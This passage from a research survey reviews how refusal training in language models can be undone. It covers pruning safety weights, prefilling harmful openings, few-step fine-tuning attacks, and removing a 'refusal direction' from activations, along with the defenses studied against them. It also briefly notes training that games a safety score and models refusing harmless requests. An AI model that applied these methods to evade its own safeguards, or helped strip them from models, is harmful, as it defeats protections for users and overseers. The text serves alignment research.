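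Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments to separate toxic from non-toxic text, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then selected 128 value vectors in GPT-2 that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Several of these raised the probability of swear words or insults. To check that the vectors affected the output, they subtracted them one at a time from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Subtracting a single value vector lowered the average score from an automated toxicity detector from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

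For DPO, Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic. Training reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 with little loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The weights barely changed. In every part of the model, their cosine similarity with the original weights stayed above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic value vectors were still there, but the residual stream that reached them had shifted slightly, so it matched their key vectors less well and activated them less. Lee and colleagues describe the shift as an offset, spread over many layers, that lets the model bypass the toxic neurons. When they reactivated these neurons with a simple intervention, the toxic behavior returned.

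Jain and colleagues also found that the capability survives. The wrappers in their counting models occupied a few neurons, whereas the offset in GPT-2 was spread through the network.

Lee later helped to correct his own explanation as a joint senior author of *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, November 2024). The paper tested how much of the improvement the toxic neurons account for in GPT-2 medium and three newer models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). Yang and colleagues took each model before DPO and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked by quieting these neurons, this change should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, and about 3% in Llama and Gemma.

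The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. In each model, between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the output away from toxicity after DPO, and most of the others moved it towards toxicity, leaving a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Lee and colleagues had considered only one group, the neurons that pointed towards toxicity and had positive activations. Copying the activations of all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. It also made the models a little worse at reproducing the content of Wikipedia sentences.

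The claim about small weight changes held up, though the claim about a few neurons did not. In the newer models, too, the value vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Yang and colleagues suggest a likely reason, the KL divergence penalty that DPO inherits from RLHF. If they are right, alignment changes so little inside a model partly because developers use a training objective that discourages change.

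### Finding the weights that refusals need

In February 2024, Wei, Huang and colleagues studied two models with real safety training, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. (This is Boyi Wei of Princeton, not Alexander Wei, who led *Jailbroken*.) The team looked for the smallest set of weights that a model needs for refusing but not for anything else. A small set might explain why safety training breaks so easily.

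They began with two sets of examples. The safety set paired harmful requests with the model's own refusals, and the utility set paired ordinary instructions with answers. For an example *x*, the loss 𝓛(*x*) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response, so a higher loss means a less likely response. Each weight then gets the score

$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|,$$

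which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight became zero, averaged over 128 examples. Jain and colleagues had ranked neurons by the same product. They kept its sign, because they were looking for parts whose removal would improve a particular task, while here only the size of the effect matters.

Many of the weights with the highest safety scores are needed for everything the model does, because refusing a request also requires reading it, understanding it and writing a grammatical sentence. When Wei and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring safety weights, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard question sets also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. They therefore took the top *q*% of weights by safety score and left out any that were also in the top *p*% by utility score. With both thresholds at 5%, this left 2.41% of all weights, so about half of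 the top safety weights were also top utility weights.

Their second method worked on ranks. A weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces of rank one, each of which controls one direction in the layer's output. For each set of examples, they found the pieces that contribute most to the layer's output and then removed

$$\Delta W=(I-\Pi^{u})\,\Pi^{s}\,W.$$

Here Π^s keeps the output directions that matter most for refusals, and (*I* − Π^u) removes any overlap with the directions that matter most for ordinary instructions. This leaves the part of the matrix that refusals use and ordinary answers mostly do not.

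The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat after some of these removals. The plain condition used unmodified requests with the normal system prompt, and none succeeded on the intact model. The suffix condition added strings from the automated attack by Zou and colleagues. The sampling condition dropped the system prompt and counted a request as successful if the model complied in any of five answers.

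| Removed from the model | Plain | Suffix | Sampling | Accuracy on question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86% of weights | 6% | 97% | 89% | 0.58 |
| 2.10% of weights | 70% | 99% | 91% | 0.53 |
| 2.41% of weights | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.51 |
| 6 of 4,096 ranks | 71% | 97% | 91% | 0.59 |

Wei and colleagues report that removing about 3% of weights or 2.5% of ranks raises the attack success rate from 0 to over 90% and leaves the model's usefulness mostly intact. Results were similar for the larger model. With less than 1% of its weights removed, the smaller model still refused most plain requests but almost none with an attack string added, so a model can lose much of its protection without a visible change in normal use.

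The fall in usefulness from 0.58 to 0.51 removes about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the six question sets offer two possible answers and the other three usually offer four. Removing six ranks did not lower the usefulness score, which makes it the more convincing result, although it reached only 71% on plain requests.

The judge is also weak because it only looked for refusal phrases in the answers to 100 harmful requests, so incoherent text would also have counted as compliance. The accuracy scores make total incoherence unlikely, but they come from multiple-choice questions and don't show whether the harmful answers were any good. The models date from 2023 and belong to one family. Wei and colleagues chose them partly because few openly available models had strong safety training, and they warn that models with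 different training might behave differently.

"Sparse" here still means about 200 million weights, three percent of seven billion. The method picks the top-scoring weights separately in each row of each matrix, so the selected weights are spread through the whole network, and the result is not evidence of a refusal module in one place.

The study also tested a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention blocks. Over half of these probes could tell harmful from harmless requests with more than 95% accuracy. But at the same level of model accuracy, deleting the heads with the best probes reduced refusals less than deleting the selected weights did. So a part of the model can carry information about harm without being the part that makes it refuse.

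### An idea borrowed from outputs

Wei and colleagues made two versions of their safety examples, one with the model's whole refusal and one with only the opening segment in which the model accepts or declines, such as "I am sorry". They took the idea of using only the opening from the July 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues, which targets the opening words.

Deleting the safety weights identified with the short version gave nearly the same trade-off between attack success and accuracy as deleting those identified with the full one. This is early evidence from inside a model that the weights behind a refusal mostly serve to start it. The short version may be enough because a base model also tends to continue an apology as a refusal, so the later words add little information about what safety training changed. The same tendency limits the comparison by Lin and colleagues.

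The two lines of research were never fully separate. Xiangyu Qi, who had led the October 2023 study of fine-tuning attacks, co-wrote this study of weights and later led the June 2024 paper that proposed a defense based on constraining the first tokens. This study already relied on an observation about outputs, although it used the opening words as a convenient way to collect data, not as an explanation.

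### Freezing the safety weights

If fine-tuning attacks work by overwriting a small set of safety weights, freezing those weights should stop the attacks. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples from Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. They then measured the attack success rate on plain harmful requests.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
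|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Deleting 3% of the weights was enough to end refusals, but freezing three times that share, the smallest in this table, made almost no difference. Freezing two thirds of the model helped somewhat against ten examples and very little against fifty. The improvement with ten examples is hard to interpret, because a model that can adjust only a third of its weights will learn less from any data, and Wei and colleagues did not freeze a random two thirds for comparison. Citing the work on GPT-2 by Lee and colleagues, they suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

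The deletions show that refusals depend on a small share of the weights. But the freezing test shows that fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing even when those weights stay unchanged, so their small number cannot be the main reason fine-tuning attacks work. Wei and colleagues propose sparsity as a measure of how brittle a model's safety is, but if fine-tuning can bypass the safety weights, a model whose refusals depended on many more of them might be just as easy to break. Testing that would take models that differ in sparsity, and the study used two from the same family.

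Sparsity is even weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because a prompt doesn't change any weights. Deleting under 1% of weights makes attack strings far more effective, which suggests a possible link, but Wei and colleagues did not examine whether the strings work by interfering with what those weights do.

The freezing result fits more easily with the other claim in this group of papers, that fine-tuning hides a capability and leaves it intact. If the knowledge needed for a harmful answer is still in the model, an attack only has to stop the refusal, and many different changes may do that. The many small shifts that Yang and colleagues later measured after DPO suggest the same thing, because when a behavior depends on slight adjustments throughout a network, there is no single set of weights to freeze.

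## June 2024: the first few output tokens

The freezing test of February 2024 suggested that fine-tuning can end refusals without changing the weights that refusals seem to need. On 10 June 2024, in the paper that named shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues proposed an account of what successful attacks change in a model's answers. They call safety training shallow if it changes a base model's next-token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They argue that this weakness contributes to several kinds of attack, including optimized suffixes, prefilling, repeated sampling and fine-tuning, but do not claim that it explains every vulnerability. In April 2025, ICLR, a large machine learning conference, announced that the paper had won one of its three Outstanding Paper awards (ICLR, 2025).

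The experiments use Llama-2-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (early 2024), along with their aligned versions. Qi and colleagues chose these two families because their safety training came closest to that of commercial models. GPT-4 judged the answers by the same rule as in the October 2023 study of fine-tuning.

### A refusal opening is nearly enough

Aligned models begin their refusals in only a few ways. Across the 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To measure the effect of these openings, Qi and colleagues prefilled them into the base models' answers and let the models continue. The table shows the share of requests that still got a harmful answer.

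| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any prefilled text, the aligned versions gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests. So prefilling a few words of refusal made a base model about as safe on this test as a model with full safety training, probably because a base model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun.

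This means training can take a shortcut to a nearly perfect safety score by making a few openings more probable and leaving everything else unchanged. In their June 2024 preprint, Qi and colleagues also called this a possible "reward hacking scheme", meaning a way to score well without doing what the developers wanted, but they kept only the word "shortcut" in the published version. The test shows that the shortcut exists, but showing that developers' training actually took it requires comparing aligned models with their base models.

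### Comparing the models partway through a harmful answer

Lin and colleagues had made such a comparison in December 2023, but on answers that the aligned model wrote itself, which for harmful requests are mostly refusals. Qi and colleagues instead took the 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. Both models then read the same request *x* and the same harmful answer *y* up to each position *k*, and the researchers computed

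$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big),$$

where *y*_{<k} is the part of the answer before position *k*.

In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. If the aligned models had learned to stop partway through a harmful answer, they would also give refusal words a higher probability than the base models do at later positions, and the divergence there would be larger. Its small size suggests that they had learned little of this. Qi and colleagues describe safety training as spending most of its KL "budget" on the first tokens, which fits the KL penalty in the RLHF formula.

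KL divergence measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so a high value could mean that a model has become more dangerous. The published version of the paper includes this caveat, but the preprint did not. Some of the early gap probably also comes from instruction tuning, which adds cheerful opening phrases.

More recent training methods produce a different curve. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) reports that, for a model trained to assess a request before answering, the divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions spreads across the assessment, peaks near the token where the model decides, and then fades. For a model trained to reason about safety, *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout answers to safety-related prompts and low on general ones. Both papers measure their own methods, and neither curve alone proves that a model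 is safer. Still, they suggest that the concentration of divergence in the opening tokens comes from a particular way of training models and is not inherent to refusing.

### Why a shallow refusal fails

The probability of a whole harmful answer *h* is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_{\le k}\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>k}\mid x,h_{\le k}).$$

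Suppose that safety training lowers the probability of a harmful opening from 0.5 to 0.001, and that once the model has written the opening, the probability of the harmful continuation is 0.9 both before and after training. The probability of the whole answer then falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, a factor of 500, although training has not changed the continuation. A developer who tests the trained model on a few hundred requests will probably never see the harmful answer.

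With the same invented numbers, it's easy to see what various attacks do:

- Prefilling the opening replaces 0.001 with 1, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.9.
- A suffix that raises the probability of the opening to 0.6 gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.
- An attacker who samples 1,000 answers gets at least one harmful answer with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1000, or about 59%.

If training had also cut the probability of the continuation to 0.05, prefilling would succeed only 5% of the time. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0 and the rest has a probability of 1. The model looks perfectly safe, but forcing the first token makes it produce the rest.

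They also give an informal reason why training has little effect on the continuation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates human-written answers, and people don't naturally write an answer that starts to help with a crime and then refuses mid-sentence. In RLHF, the reward depends on the model's own answers. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening and so is rarely penalized for continuing one. In the example above, only about one sampled answer in a thousand would give the training process any information about the continuation. Qi and colleagues did not prove this explanation or test it by changing either training stage, but *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) later derived a related effect formally.

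The prefilling results largely agree with the account. Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first tokens of the harmful answers and left the system prompt empty, which generally makes the attack stronger. The attack success rate was 0% with nothing prefilled, 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. It then fell to 48.2% with 80 tokens and 47.9% with 160.

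Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as expected if refusal is shallow. But the rate leveled off at just over half, below the 68.6% that the base model reached with no help. The comparison is rough, because the base model was continuing its own text rather than text supplied to it. It still suggests that some effect of safety training lasts beyond the opening, so "mostly shallow" describes this model better than "shallow".

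Prefilling attacks were already known. Qi and colleagues cite a December 2023 paper by Vega and colleagues and two other uses from 2024, and they acknowledge that earlier jailbreaks had exploited forms of the same weakness.

In October 2025, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues showed in *Any-Depth Alignment* that newer models also have this weakness, by prefilling longer harmful answers into aligned models from several developers. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, 25 prefilled tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, the open models OpenAI released in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they would count a model that changed the subject without refusing as a failure. Their rates are therefore not comparable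 with the GPT-4 grades from 2024, but a fall from 100% to 10% is too large for the scoring method to explain.

### Six gradient steps

Prefilling doesn't change the weights, but fine-tuning does. To apply the same idea to fine-tuning attacks, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions and answers in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, which is fewer than four passes through the data.

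At each token position, they then measured the loss on the training token, the size of the gradient that this loss produces, and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the aligned model it started from. They computed the KL divergence on the fine-tuned model's own answers to the 330 test requests. All three measurements were largest at the first few positions.

The earlier invented probabilities show why the loss should behave this way. A harmful opening with probability 0.001 has a loss of −ln(0.001), or about 6.9, while a harmful continuation with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. The model already learned how to continue during pretraining, so nearly all the loss, and nearly all the resulting change to the weights, comes from the opening. Training on an attacker's data therefore quickly undoes safety training at the few tokens where it had its main effect.

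This is a more specific version of the guess by Qi, Zeng and colleagues in October 2023 that safety training makes only surface-level changes. It would also help explain the freezing result, since many different changes to the weights could make a few opening tokens more probable.

Harmless data can have a similar effect. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to write database queries and to summarize dialogues, and again found much larger gradients at the first tokens. Instruction tuning had made the model very confident that an answer to a normal request begins with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new training examples began directly with a query or a summary. Training the model to skip this opening produced large updates at the positions where refusals begin.

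Most of the safety loss happened early. The attack success rate was 13.6% with the database queries and 22.1% with the summaries after ten gradient steps, and 14.9% and 25.5% after a full run of more than 600 steps. The paper hypothesizes that the large early updates to cheerful openings also weaken refusals. This is more specific than the two causes that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had suggested, and it implies that gentler first steps should preserve refusals, which one of the paper's control experiments later supported.

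### Training a model to recover

If the missing suppression of later tokens causes these failures, adding it should reduce them. Qi and colleagues did this with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one has a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The model reads the request and the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, and then trains to write the refusal from there:

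$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

The second term trains the model on harmless requests *x′* with its own original answers *y′*, so that it stays useful. The weight α was 0.2. Half the time *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. When *k* is above zero, the answer breaks off partway through and turns into an apology, which makes no sense as English and so rarely appears in ordinary training data.

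Meta had not released its safety training data, so the researchers could not train Llama 2 this way from the start. Instead, they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, a procedure they call "inherently sub-optimal".

The further training raised the KL divergence from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers and made the model more resistant to every attack that had worked on it before.

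| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, the attack's original test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Requests disguised as code | 82.5% | 53.5% |

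The results for two of these attacks are worst cases. For the suffix attack, the researchers ran the search ten times and averaged the three most successful runs. For the sampling attack, they generated an answer under every setting in a long list and kept the most harmful one.

The prefilling result is the most dramatic but the least surprising, because the training examples were themselves prefilled harmful answers. The suffix results are better evidence of a general effect, since no suffix appeared in training. In the paper's examples, the model either refuses at once or starts with "Sure" and then corrects itself. Disguising a request as code still worked more than half the time. That attack looks more like the mismatched generalization described in *Jailbroken*, and training a model to stop partway through an answer may not help much if it never treats the request as harmful.

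The best evidence that depth matters comes from a control experiment in which Qi and colleagues varied the maximum length of the harmful openings in training. The table gives the attack success rate by number of prefilled tokens.

| Longest harmful opening in training | 5 prefilled | 20 prefilled | 40 prefilled | 160 prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
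| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

A model trained to recover from harmful openings of at most five tokens lost most of its protection by the time openings reached 40 tokens. A model trained on openings of up to 100 tokens still refused well at 160, so its training generalized to openings longer than its examples. Protection increased with the depth of the training, as expected if depth is the relevant cause.

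The training made the model only slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming rose or fell by less than 1.5 points. These tests do not directly check whether a model refuses more harmless requests, but Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 2 does so after this training.

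They also tested deeper recovery training on a 2024 version of Gemma-2-9B. With 500 prefilled tokens, the model with this training refused 47.0% of the 330 requests, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary aligned model. Zhang and colleagues argue, however, that this only moves the point of failure further into the answer and starts an arms race between deeper training and deeper attacks. The training also did not help against every jailbreak. One automated attack that rewrites prompts succeeded on 94% of requests with recovery training and 92% without it.

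Other groups have since built on the idea. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) combines the same kind of recovery example with a second objective that directly lowers the probability of harmful text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses preference training in stages and measures how strongly each model suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer. Averaged over three models, suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the staged method, and resistance to prefilling also improved. The score of 3.3 indicates that standard DPO has some effect that far into an answer.

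#### Recovery training and fine-tuning attacks

Recovery training protected much less against someone who could change the model's weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained model on the same data that had broken the original model's safety training.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 53.9% |
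| Hidden trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Recovery training appears to protect the model well against fine-tuning on harmless data, but its protection against deliberate attacks is weak. The preprint said the recovery-trained model had "better durability" against fine-tuning, which the published version changed to "slightly better". Extending a refusal further into the answer apparently doesn't make it much harder to train away.

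The good figures on harmless data come from plain requests, with nothing prefilled. But when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma-2 model on Alpaca for only 50 steps and then prefilled 100 harmful tokens, refusals fell from 90% to 10%. The refusal at the start of the answer seems to be able to survive harmless training even when the newly learned ability to stop partway disappears.

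### Constraining the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues also tried leaving the aligned model as it was and limiting what later fine-tuning could do to its first tokens. Xu and colleagues had used a related idea against jailbreaks in February 2024, when they raised the probability of safety disclaimers at the early positions of an answer. The June paper applies it to training, with a loss that replaces the ordinary one:

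$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\Big(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big)\Big].$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β_t sets how strict the constraint is at position *t*. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient at each position multiplied by a weight,

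$$w_t=2\,\sigma\Big(-\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big).$$

At the start of fine-tuning the two models are identical, so the logarithm is zero, the weight is 1, and training proceeds normally. Suppose training then makes some token ten times as probable as in the aligned model. With β = 2, the weight falls to about 0.02, and further training hardly raises that token's probability. With β = 0.1, the weight is still about 0.89. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could adapt almost freely after the fifth token. They also show that the loss follows from a reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, except that the penalty's strength is set separately for each token position.

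The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning. Before it, all of them were below 2%.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary loss | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
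| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Math word problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The models learned the harmless tasks about as well as with ordinary training. Llama's accuracy on the math problems was the main exception, at 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

The control experiments support the claim that the early positions are what matter. With a weak constraint (β = 0.1) at every position, the harmful-examples attack succeeded 86.2% of the time. With a strict constraint (β = 2) at every position, it succeeded 0.5% of the time, but accuracy on the math problems fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before any fine-tuning. A strict constraint on only the first five tokens gave nearly the same safety without the loss of accuracy.

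A second control, for warmup, complicates the result for harmless data. The constrained runs used a warmup, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and the ordinary runs did not. They used it because the constraint has no effect at the very beginning, when the weight is 1, so large first steps could undo the model's refusals before the constraint takes effect. The table separates the effects of the warmup and the constraint for Llama-2.

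| Fine-tuning data | Neither | Warmup only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mostly from the constraint. This is true for the harmful examples, where the warmup alone did nothing, but not for the dialogue summaries, where the warmup alone gave nearly the whole benefit and the constraint alone gave almost none. The dialogue summary result supports their hypothesis that harmless data does its damage through a few oversized early updates. It also means that the warmup, which is much simpler than the new loss, prevents most of that damage, at least on these datasets.

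The constrained loss is a defense for companies that let customers fine-tune models on company servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Since the constraint protects only the opening of a response, a constrained model is presumably as vulnerable to prefilling as it was before.

*Safety Anchor* (2026) compares several defenses against harmful fine-tuning, including one labeled DeepAlign, which constrains output probabilities and appears to be this loss. The average harmfulness score was 70.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, 23.7 with DeepAlign, and 5.68 with the paper's own method. DeepAlign also lost accuracy on classification tasks. Answers in those tasks may be only a token or two long, so a constraint on the first five tokens would cover everything the model has to learn.

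Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, also constrained a few tokens, but chose them by identity instead of position. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned model from 2024, with its base model at every position of the aligned model's answers to harmful requests. They picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, such as "I", "cannot" and "provide". When they raised the scores of these tokens while Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answers, the attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of 50 random tokens instead left it at 35.0%. Blocking the 50 safety tokens raised it only to 41.5%, so the model could mostly refuse without them. This doesn't fit well with the claim by Wang and colleagues that refusals depend strongly on these tokens.

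### How behavioral the evidence is

Most of this evidence is behavioral. The tests with prefilled openings require only control over the start of the answer and a judge to evaluate the rest. The per-token comparison also uses only outputs, although in practice it requires access to the weights of both models.

The gradient measurements are internal evidence, but limited. Qi and colleagues reported only the size of the gradient at each token position, which doesn't show which weights or layers are involved. Much of the pattern also follows from the outputs, since a token to which the model assigns very low probability produces both a large loss and a large gradient.

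The researchers defined the goals of both interventions entirely in terms of outputs, such as a refusal after a harmful opening or an unchanged probability for the first five tokens. They did not examine how the network met these goals, so their account shows where the weakness is in the answer but not where it is in the model. This matters less to a developer, who can change the training data without knowing the mechanism, than to someone who wants to know why a few gradient steps are enough to undo safety training.

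In discussing related work, Qi and colleagues call studies of fine-tuning through interpretability or pruning "distinct but somewhat related" to their own. They cite two, the wrapper study by Jain and colleagues and the February 2024 pruning study of Llama 2. Xiangyu Qi, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson co-wrote both the pruning study and the June paper. The June paper does not test whether recovery training spreads refusals over more weights or whether the constrained loss leaves the weights found in the pruning study intact, though either test would have connected the two results.

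The authors acknowledge that depth could mean more than position in the answer. They mention a model's ability to stay safe after further training as another kind of depth, and cite the pruning study for it. They also point to a method, developed at the same time as theirs, that trains a model to break off a harmful answer by disrupting its activations. Like the recovery examples, this method aims to produce a model that can stop after a bad start, but it works directly on the model's internal state.

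## Mid-2024: refusal and jailbreaks in the model's activations

The first-token account of June 2024 traced the weakness of safety training to the start of the answer. Six weeks earlier, on 27 April, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues had published *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They reported that refusals depend on one direction in a chat model's residual stream. Removing that direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

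### Removing and adding a direction

Arditi and colleagues first looked for the neurons and attention heads that produce a refusal. They found the rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it, so they tried a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests cause the model to represent one common feature, which then triggers the refusal. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals and inserting it should cause them.

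To find the feature, they ran a model on a set *H* of harmful instructions and a set *S* of harmless ones. They recorded the residual stream **h** at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer begins, and subtracted one average from the other at every layer *l*:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x).$$

This difference of means gives one candidate direction per layer. They kept the candidate whose removal worked best on a separate set of harmful requests.

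Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the residual stream that lies along it. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, the vector **h** becomes **h** − (r̂·**h**)r̂. In two dimensions, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so removing one direction leaves nearly all of it unchanged. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token, which kept later layers from restoring it. To add the direction, they changed only the layer it came from and set its strength to the average measured on harmful prompts.

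The paper that followed, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, extends the result to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In the forum post, Arditi and colleagues tested removing the direction on 100 harmful requests in ten categories. They scored the answers with a list of refusal phrases and with a classifier that checks whether an answer is harmful. They tested adding the direction on 128 harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning, saying this would be unethical and potentially harmful.

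They also made the removal permanent by editing a model's weights, without further training. People who share open models quickly adopted the technique. In a later comment on the forum post, a project supervisor counted about 5,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face whose names refer to an adaptation of it.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, note that removing the refusal direction has little effect on most ability tests but lowers scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. When they repeated that test on seven models released in 2024, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Gemma 2 9B's score, for example, fell from 61.1 to 52.8.

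This intervention is more precise than the deletions of February 2024, when Wei and colleagues had to remove over 2% of Llama 2's weights to end most refusals, which also reduced the model's accuracy somewhat. It is also strong causal evidence, because the researchers changed the supposed cause in both directions and refusals changed accordingly.

The refusal direction explains less about how refusals arise. Arditi and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand how a model computes the direction from a harmful request or turns it into the words of a refusal. They used the name for convenience and made no claim about the direction's meaning, which might be "harm" or "danger" instead. A single direction also does not explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, or why safety training produced the direction.

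### Six weeks before, one week after

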